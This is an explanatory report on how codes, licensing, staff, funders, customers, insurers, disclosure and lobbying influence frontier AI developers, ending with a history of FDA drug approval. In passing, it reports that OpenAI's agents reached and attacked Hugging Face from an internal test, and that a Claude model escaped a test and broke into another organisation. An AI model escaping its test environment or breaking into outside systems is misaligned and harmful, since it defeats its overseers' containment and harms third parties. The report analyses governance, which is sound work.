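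IEEE can also act against non-members who take part in its activities, according to its *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021). Like the ACM, it cannot bar the people it penalises from working in their profession. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a member's five-year suspension, which did not affect the member's right to work as an engineer.

IEEE also used to defend engineers against their employers. *IEEE Ethics*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a campaigner who wants this support restored, describes three engineers who found safety problems in the automatic train controls of San Francisco's BART railway in 1972. BART fired them after they took their concerns to senior managers. In 1975 IEEE's lawyers argued in a court brief that engineers have an implied contractual duty to practise ethically, so an employer must not dismiss them for doing so. The case ended in a settlement. IEEE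 later supported an engineer who had tried to fix New York's emergency call system and another who had found a defect in an infant incubator, but it stopped all such support in 1998.

This help came only after the engineers had lost their jobs, and the incubator's maker had refused to fix the defect. Still, a society can promise to pay for lawyers without a licensing law, and that promise could make an employee more willing to object. It would probably help a worried engineer at a frontier developer more than another code of ethics would.

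### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

A code could also influence developers without penalties if reading it changed what engineers were willing to do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that the culture rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

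The participants then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the company's software cheated on pollution tests. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

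The small sample weakens this evidence against codes. The share willing to cheat was about five percentage points higher among professionals who had seen the code, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 24. A code would be well worth having if it led one engineer in eight not to write such software, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

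The comparison group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's code adds to such a statement, not what happens when a company ignores ethics. Participants only reported what they would do, with no manager pressing them to give in. An engineer under that pressure in a real dispute might use a code to justify refusing. The experiment also could not test a code that engineers could lose their licence for breaking.

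McNamara and colleagues based their design on a 1998 study of business students, which had also found no effect. They cite several other studies, mostly of managers and business students, in which people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical decisions. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with AI developers. Showing engineers a code probably doesn't change their decisions much, though a small benefit remains possible.

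One result suggests that knowing about a real scandal might influence engineers more than a code does. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the cheating software. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so these students may already have cared more about ethics. But an engineer can learn from a real disaster exactly what not to build, whereas codes often lack practical guidance. An engineer who consults a general code learns that avoiding harm is important, but not how many successful jailbreaks make a model unfit for release. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) links this lack of guidance to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism.

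### Conferences as gatekeepers

Many AI researchers care more about getting a paper into a leading conference than about belonging to a professional society, because publications help them get jobs. A conference can therefore withhold something they want by rejecting their papers.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring papers to include a statement on their broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they could refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, and the organisers rejected a few papers on ethical grounds.

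Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos examined 300 of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Authors wrote about subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but some were much more specific than others. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show that the requirement changed what anyone researched. Many authors probably wrote the statement after finishing the work, when it was too late to choose a safer project.

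In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects, and they may answer no. The 2020 rule did increase disclosure, the second step of influence, because few machine-learning papers had included such a section before. But it applied to individual papers, which rarely describe a developer's most important decisions.

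Conferences lose even this influence when companies stop submitting their main work. OpenAI self-published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 and withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Developers still publish many smaller studies, and their younger researchers may want a conference paper for their next job. But companies don't need a conference's approval to train or release a frontier model.

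### Whom researchers trust

Surveys show that AI researchers hold views that might support stronger norms. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents highly trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. Most also wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

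That survey took place three years before ChatGPT's release. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. Of these, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them cannot show whether trust fell.

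Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The people best placed to challenge a developer from inside therefore seem to trust the industry more than academics do. This could be because they know more about its safeguards, because the most worried researchers avoid or leave such jobs, or because people tend to think well of their employers.

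### The case for licensing AI engineers

Even a worried employee has good reasons to stay quiet. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) explain that society would benefit if every developer refused unethical work, but a developer who refuses alone may be replaced by someone who does the work.

A 2023 BCS survey suggests that this fear is realistic. According to Tech Monitor, 19% of the 1,304 IT professionals who answered had faced an ethical challenge over a high-stakes system in the previous year. Of those, 41% got no support from their organisation, and apparently 13% faced threats of discipline or dismissal if they raised concerns. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, and most respondents probably didn't work on frontier models.

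Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence, modelled on medicine, for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and write a common code. Developers who broke the code could lose their licence, so if one refused an employer's request to break it, a replacement would have the same reason to refuse.

Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, describes what a licensing system for AI engineers would need. Engineers would study at accredited universities and follow practice guidelines that independent experts keep up to date. Professional tribunals could fine or suspend them, and people harmed by their work could sue them for malpractice. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them a reason to avoid risky projects. In a 2025 article in the Washington University Law Review,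 Sharma adds that licensing would act on engineering decisions as people make them, whereas most regulation deals with the finished product. This is an advantage because licensing could then cover training and internal use.

One objection to licensing AI engineers is that their field is young and lacks an agreed body of knowledge and standards. Sharma acknowledges that the legal scholar Bryan Choi has raised this doubt, and the ACM itself opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 as premature. Sharma replies that professions start with crude minimum rules and improve them, and that licensing would force engineers to begin. Crude rules work well for gross negligence, such as releasing a powerful model without testing it at all, but less well for difficult cases. Competent engineers could disagree about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-5 before fixing the attack that AISI had found,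 and a tribunal would have no settled standard for judging them.

Experience with software is discouraging too. American licensing boards introduced an exam for professional software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Most employers didn't ask for the licence, so the low turnout mainly shows that few engineers want a voluntary one. Canada went further by reserving the title "software engineer" in every province and territory, but NiFhaolain and colleagues report that regulators there have struggled to separate the profession from ordinary software development. Frontier developers could easily avoid a rule about titles, since OpenAI and Anthropic already call many of their engineers "members of technical staff".

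Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and most of them see only a small part of it. An engineer who improves the efficiency of training may have no idea what the finished model can do, so it would be unfair to take away that person's licence over a dangerous release. NiFhaolain and colleagues address this with a narrower plan, under which only a licensed "AI Architect" would have to approve certain systems during development and deployment. The law would protect the architect from dismissal for refusing.

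Requiring an architect's signature makes one person responsible, but the architect would still depend on what colleagues disclosed, and so would need a right to see test results and internal incident reports. A company could also look for an architect who was unlikely to object. The plan would work better than universal licensing if AI takes over more of the engineering, as AISI's directors warned the British prime minister it was starting to do. A company that needs fewer engineers is less constrained by their refusal, but it would still need the architect's signature.

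If only California required a licence, a developer could move the work to Texas or London. Lawmakers could instead require a licensed person to approve any model on sale in their territory, wherever the company trained it. A company that wanted to keep its customers there could not avoid the rule by moving. But, like other rules tied to sale, it would not cover models used only inside the company.

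Licensing everyone who works on AI therefore looks like a poor first step. Requiring a licensed professional to sign off on the most capable models is more practical, but it would also depend on standards that do not yet exist. Strümke and colleagues accept that professional codes might have less effect than they expect.

### Britain's code for people who check AI

Britain has begun to professionalise AI work, starting with the people who assess AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out a plan in September 2025 to create a recognised profession for them. The resulting AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium began an initial year of work in June 2026. BCS leads it, and the members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, according to BCS's *Government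 launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

The consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and a guide to the information they should be able to see. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code. The code was still in preparation in September 2026, according to *One year on* by the trade association techUK.

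Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, argued that month for moving faster. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, where people need more than technical ability to practise. In a new survey, four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

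The consortium's code is for assessors, so it would not have applied to the engineers who set up OpenAI's test environment. It could still affect developers indirectly, because an assessor who approved a careless report would risk losing work if customers and governments hired only registered assessors. The guide to information could also help evaluators resist redactions like those METR had to accept at Anthropic. But the plan does not oblige developers to hire registered assessors or hand over the information. The government's aim is partly commercial, since it hopes to expand an assurance industry that was already worth about £1 billion in 2024.

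### Staff pressure inside the companies

Collective pressure from employees has so far changed more at AI companies than any professional code has. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it promised not to design AI for weapons. The company had wanted more work of this kind, so the staff very probably changed its decision. Google removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

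A similar protest six years later had no visible result. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August, Time magazine reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response. The contracts had become more valuable to Google by then, and only about 5% of DeepMind's staff had signed.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. This is probably the clearest case of staff reversing a decision at a frontier developer, but they used their power against the nonprofit board that was supposed to restrain the company. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Employees can therefore bring commercial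 pressure as well as safety norms into a company's decisions.

Resignations have had mixed effects. Several senior researchers left OpenAI from late 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which in 2023 became the first leading developer to publish a safety framework. But they also created another strong competitor in the race that worried them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but OpenAI still dissolved the team.

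In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a permanent promise not to criticise the company. The publicity led OpenAI to tell former staff within days that it would not enforce those promises. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had already been changing its exit documents, but its decision also released people who had signed years earlier, making it easier for them to talk about safety. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for anonymous ways to report risks and for protection against retaliation. A California law, SB 53, has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

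The law still leaves many employees exposed. SB 53's special protection covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A reckless release may be legal, so reporting one may not be protected. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it helps less when the Act does not apply to a model, and lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing.

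Staff concern had become much more widespread by late 2026. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If either company does so, it will be hard to tell how much was due to staff pressure and how much to the test results that alarmed staff, because managers have seen the same results.

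Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be a real change to a release, but it might not resolve the worried staff's concerns. As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face from an internal test.

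## Money as a source of influence: funders, customers, insurers and lobbying

A company will usually accept the conditions of a funder, customer or insurer if it badly needs the money, but it has little reason to accept them if it can easily get the money elsewhere.

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit funded by donations, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving promised it $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head joined its board. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. After that, a $30 million grant would have been very unlikely to secure a board seat.

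### Grants compared with a developer's revenue

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving alone expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

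Public grants are much smaller. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million, some of it from philanthropic funders, for research on safe AI. AISI opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and its partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, about $185 million a day, it takes in as much in ten days or so as all the listed philanthropies together expect to give in a year, and it takes in the £15 million in less than three hours. Its share sale in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which is 45 times the year's expected grants.

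A foundation is therefore very unlikely to change a frontier developer's plans by offering or refusing it a grant. Grants matter much more to outside evaluators and academic safety researchers, who often have few other sources of money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that British and American government testers had used benchmarks it funded to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, tests hacking skills. The foundation was describing its own success, and the testers might have built similar benchmarks without it. Still, the grants probably helped determine which dangerous abilities the governments could measure at the time.

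Some of these funders also profit when developers do well. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder runs the team responsible for those grants. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for another fund on the list, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also invested. An evaluator that takes no money from developers may therefore still depend on people who own part of one, though this doesn't prove that these funders favour lenient evaluators.

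Evaluators can also have financial ties. According to Epoch AI's *Support Us*, the research institute does paid work for industry, promises to disclose sponsorship, and holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. The promise matters because OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark.

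### Who runs and funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives the best overall picture of this market. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so, just over two per system card.

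The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' model cards, and developers had funded some of the evaluators that assessed them. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplied much of the money. This concentration was significantly greater than chance alone would produce.

A developer should test its own model far more often than outsiders do, so a high internal share is not bad in itself. The count also doesn't measure how much each evaluation mattered. A month of test attacks by AISI could change a product more than 20 routine internal benchmarks would. Developers choose what to cite, so the cards may omit confidential government tests or outside findings that a company disliked. The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so they may have missed some ties to developers.

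The concentration is a practical problem even if every funder behaves well. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the small number of specialised private evaluators. If one large foundation changed its priorities, several developers could lose the same outside evaluator at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says philanthropic support is too unpredictable and, like Kalkar and colleagues, proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

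### The Pentagon as a customer

Developers need customers more than they need grants, and customers can ask for fewer restrictions as well as more. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has asked Anthropic for both. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department also tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

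In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

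On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

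Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Hegseth then formally designated the company a risk under two laws. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

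The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. It was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or roughly half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which the growth rates in Fortune's report imply was about $4.7 billion. Hegseth's threat was serious because it extended to Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

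The Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its remaining limits on military use. But Anthropic made these concessions during ordinary bargaining, before the ultimatum, and there is no sign that the ultimatum led to further concessions.

The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The first of the two laws concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. She noted that the official who had called the company a hostile party emailed it two days later about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

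On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that motive is irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but the judges replied that the company shapes every new version through training and that the military cannot use old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

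Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is a strong objection because a supplier that has seen how Anthropic was treated may never propose a restriction, and court records would not show that it had held back.

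On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government and commercial business. The government has also found Anthropic hard to do without. News reports cited in Lin's order indicate that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

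### When insurers can require safeguards

An insurer can require safeguards if a company needs cover and the insurer knows which precautions reduce losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the usual tools: charging riskier companies more, making them bear part of each loss, monitoring them, or refusing cover until they adopt a safety measure. For example, a developer might pay a lower premium if it let outsiders test its containment every quarter.

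Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. Trout cites cases in which they did, and others in which insurers encouraged box-ticking or undercharged to win customers.

This model works less well for catastrophic risks. Suppose each of five developers has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage. A premium that just covers the expected loss is $100 million per developer, or $500 million a year for all five. The insurer would need 200 years of premiums to pay one claim, which could come in the first year. If the true chance is one in 100, the premium is a tenth of what it should be, and the insurer may not find out until the disaster happens. Car insurers avoid this problem because they see thousands of similar accidents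 every year.

Developers also have too little reason to buy enough insurance. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if it has $50 billion and causes $500 billion in damage, other people bear nine-tenths of the cost. A high stock market value, such as Anthropic's roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, is only partly reassuring, because it could collapse after the disaster the company would have to pay for.

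Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Members of a mutual would have a reason to watch each other, since all would pay for one company's disaster. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in such a market, although the company did not fund the research.

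The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and then share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion. Their liability stops there, so even this long-established system leaves Congress to decide how to cover damage above that limit.

In 2025 many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from policies. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk under any conditions gives a developer no reason to add a safeguard. There is no public case of an insurer getting a frontier developer to change its safeguards or release date.

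### What a listed developer must disclose

Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, American securities law has required it to publish regular accounts and describe material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a false claim about a safeguard could be expensive.

The filings have already led Anthropic to disclose more about its finances, including an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A private company could have kept these figures to itself, so this is real influence at the second step, disclosure. Anthropic also describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan, 2026,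 *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

Such information could help outsiders check safety promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Gan calculates from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. Outsiders would still need to know how much of that spending went to safety research, which is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable.

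Securities law protects investors, though, and their interests can differ from the public's. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another organisation, as a Claude model did in 2026, the developer might not have to report it under this rule.

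Going public can also add pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with commitments this large has to keep growing, and its shareholders may object to a long delay for safety.

### Lobbying, campaigns and jobs

Developers also spend money to influence the governments that regulate them. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120%, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending roughly $3 million a year on federal lobbying, and Meta was spending more than $26 million across all its interests.

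Campaign money has grown much faster. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million, more than 12 times CAISI's yearly budget. The group opposes strict state AI laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence legislators elsewhere whether or not its target wins, because they see that they might be targeted too if they sponsor a similar bill.

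AI companies do not all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Industry money can also support regulation, then, but voters still have to choose between candidates whom rival AI interests have helped to fund.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 to find out how industry influence works. Under their definition, a law counts as regulatory capture only if it is bad and the industry had a part in it.

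Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, as a way companies influence policy. Experts in 13 named direct advocacy, and experts in 10 named influence over academics, which companies can gain by funding research. Most worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out small competitors. They cited attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

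Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, recruited partly through personal referrals, and excluded people then working for developers. The interviews also predate the large campaign funds, so they are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how much they have now.

The prospect of a job can also influence officials, because someone who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to anger it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Neither appointment shows that Kelly or Sunak favoured those companies while in office.

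People also move from developers to government, which helps governments because few people without experience at a developer know how to test a frontier model. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barring officials from joining developers for a long time after they leave government would reduce the conflict of interest, but it could also make it harder for AISI and the EU AI Office to hire the experts they need.

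## Medicine's regulators: what approval before sale achieved and cost

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. This system, called approval regulation, gives the FDA much more control over drugs than American or European authorities have over the release of AI models. Some people want to copy it for AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested releasing new models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Economists and doctors have studied the FDA's effects for more than 50 years, so we have far more evidence about the FDA than about any AI regulator.

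### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its results and a plan for the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to stop it. Human trials then normally run in three phases, for which the FDA's guide for patients gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Main question | Drugs that move on |
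|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose is safe? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does the benefit outweigh the harm? | 25–30% |

On these figures, if 100 drugs enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven pass it. The company then submits its evidence to the FDA. Its experts take six to ten months to review the evidence, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a similar system for AI. The FDA approves most of the applications it receives, because the weakest drugs have already dropped out.

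Drug companies do so much testing partly because they have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Unclear evidence keeps the drug off the market, whereas it helps the company under an ordinary safety law, where an authority has to show that a product is dangerous. A company that tests a heart drug on 300 patients when it would take 3,000 to detect the benefit may lose years of work, so companies often discuss a trial's design with the FDA before they start.

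Even without a regulator, companies would test drugs and abandon some of them, because doctors want evidence too. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that companies test more because the FDA demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. A company also expects to need approval for its next drug, so it has a reason to keep the FDA's trust. This influence corresponds to the fifth step for AI developers, because it changes how a company develops a product years before the approval decision.

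The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approval because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Manufacturers must report serious side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or further studies. Some dangers still emerge late. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it that year after a trial linked long-term use to roughly twice the risk of heart attack and stroke.

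### The disasters behind the law

The first national drug law, in 1906, mainly concerned labels. In 1916 government chemists tested Clark Stanley's "snake oil" liniment and found it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. According to *Certified Safe*, the company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining bottles. Selling an untested, poisonous drug was not in itself illegal, so the FDA seized the bottles on the grounds that the label said "elixir", which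 falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA normally had only 60 days to object, after which the company could start selling. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the company had been giving tablets to doctors, supposedly for research.

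In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over human trials, ended the automatic approval of drugs when a review deadline passed, and required companies to prove that their drugs work. The effectiveness requirement would have done little to prevent the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, and the disaster led enough members of Congress to vote for a wider reform.

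The new requirement also applied to drugs that companies had put on the market since 1938 with evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had completed its review of most of these 3,443 products and had judged 2,225 effective and 1,051, nearly a third of the total, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective ones for years, which is strong evidence that customers' experience and a company's reputation were not enough to remove such products from the market.

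### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973. Using data from before 1962, his model predicted that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the new law, roughly the earlier average. The actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman calculated that consumers lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

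His baseline is disputed because the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries that had not adopted the American law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s and become more cautious after thalidomide.

In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated the effect of the American law requiring proof of effectiveness by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet have such a requirement. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. Britain is an imperfect baseline because it had also tightened its safety checks and its companies wanted to sell in America. Still, the comparison suggests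 that the law caused a substantial part of the American fall, but by no means all of it.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He relied partly on how doctors' use of new drugs changed over time, reasoning that doctors would stop using drugs that did not work. The FDA's later review suggests that doctors often could not tell which drugs worked.

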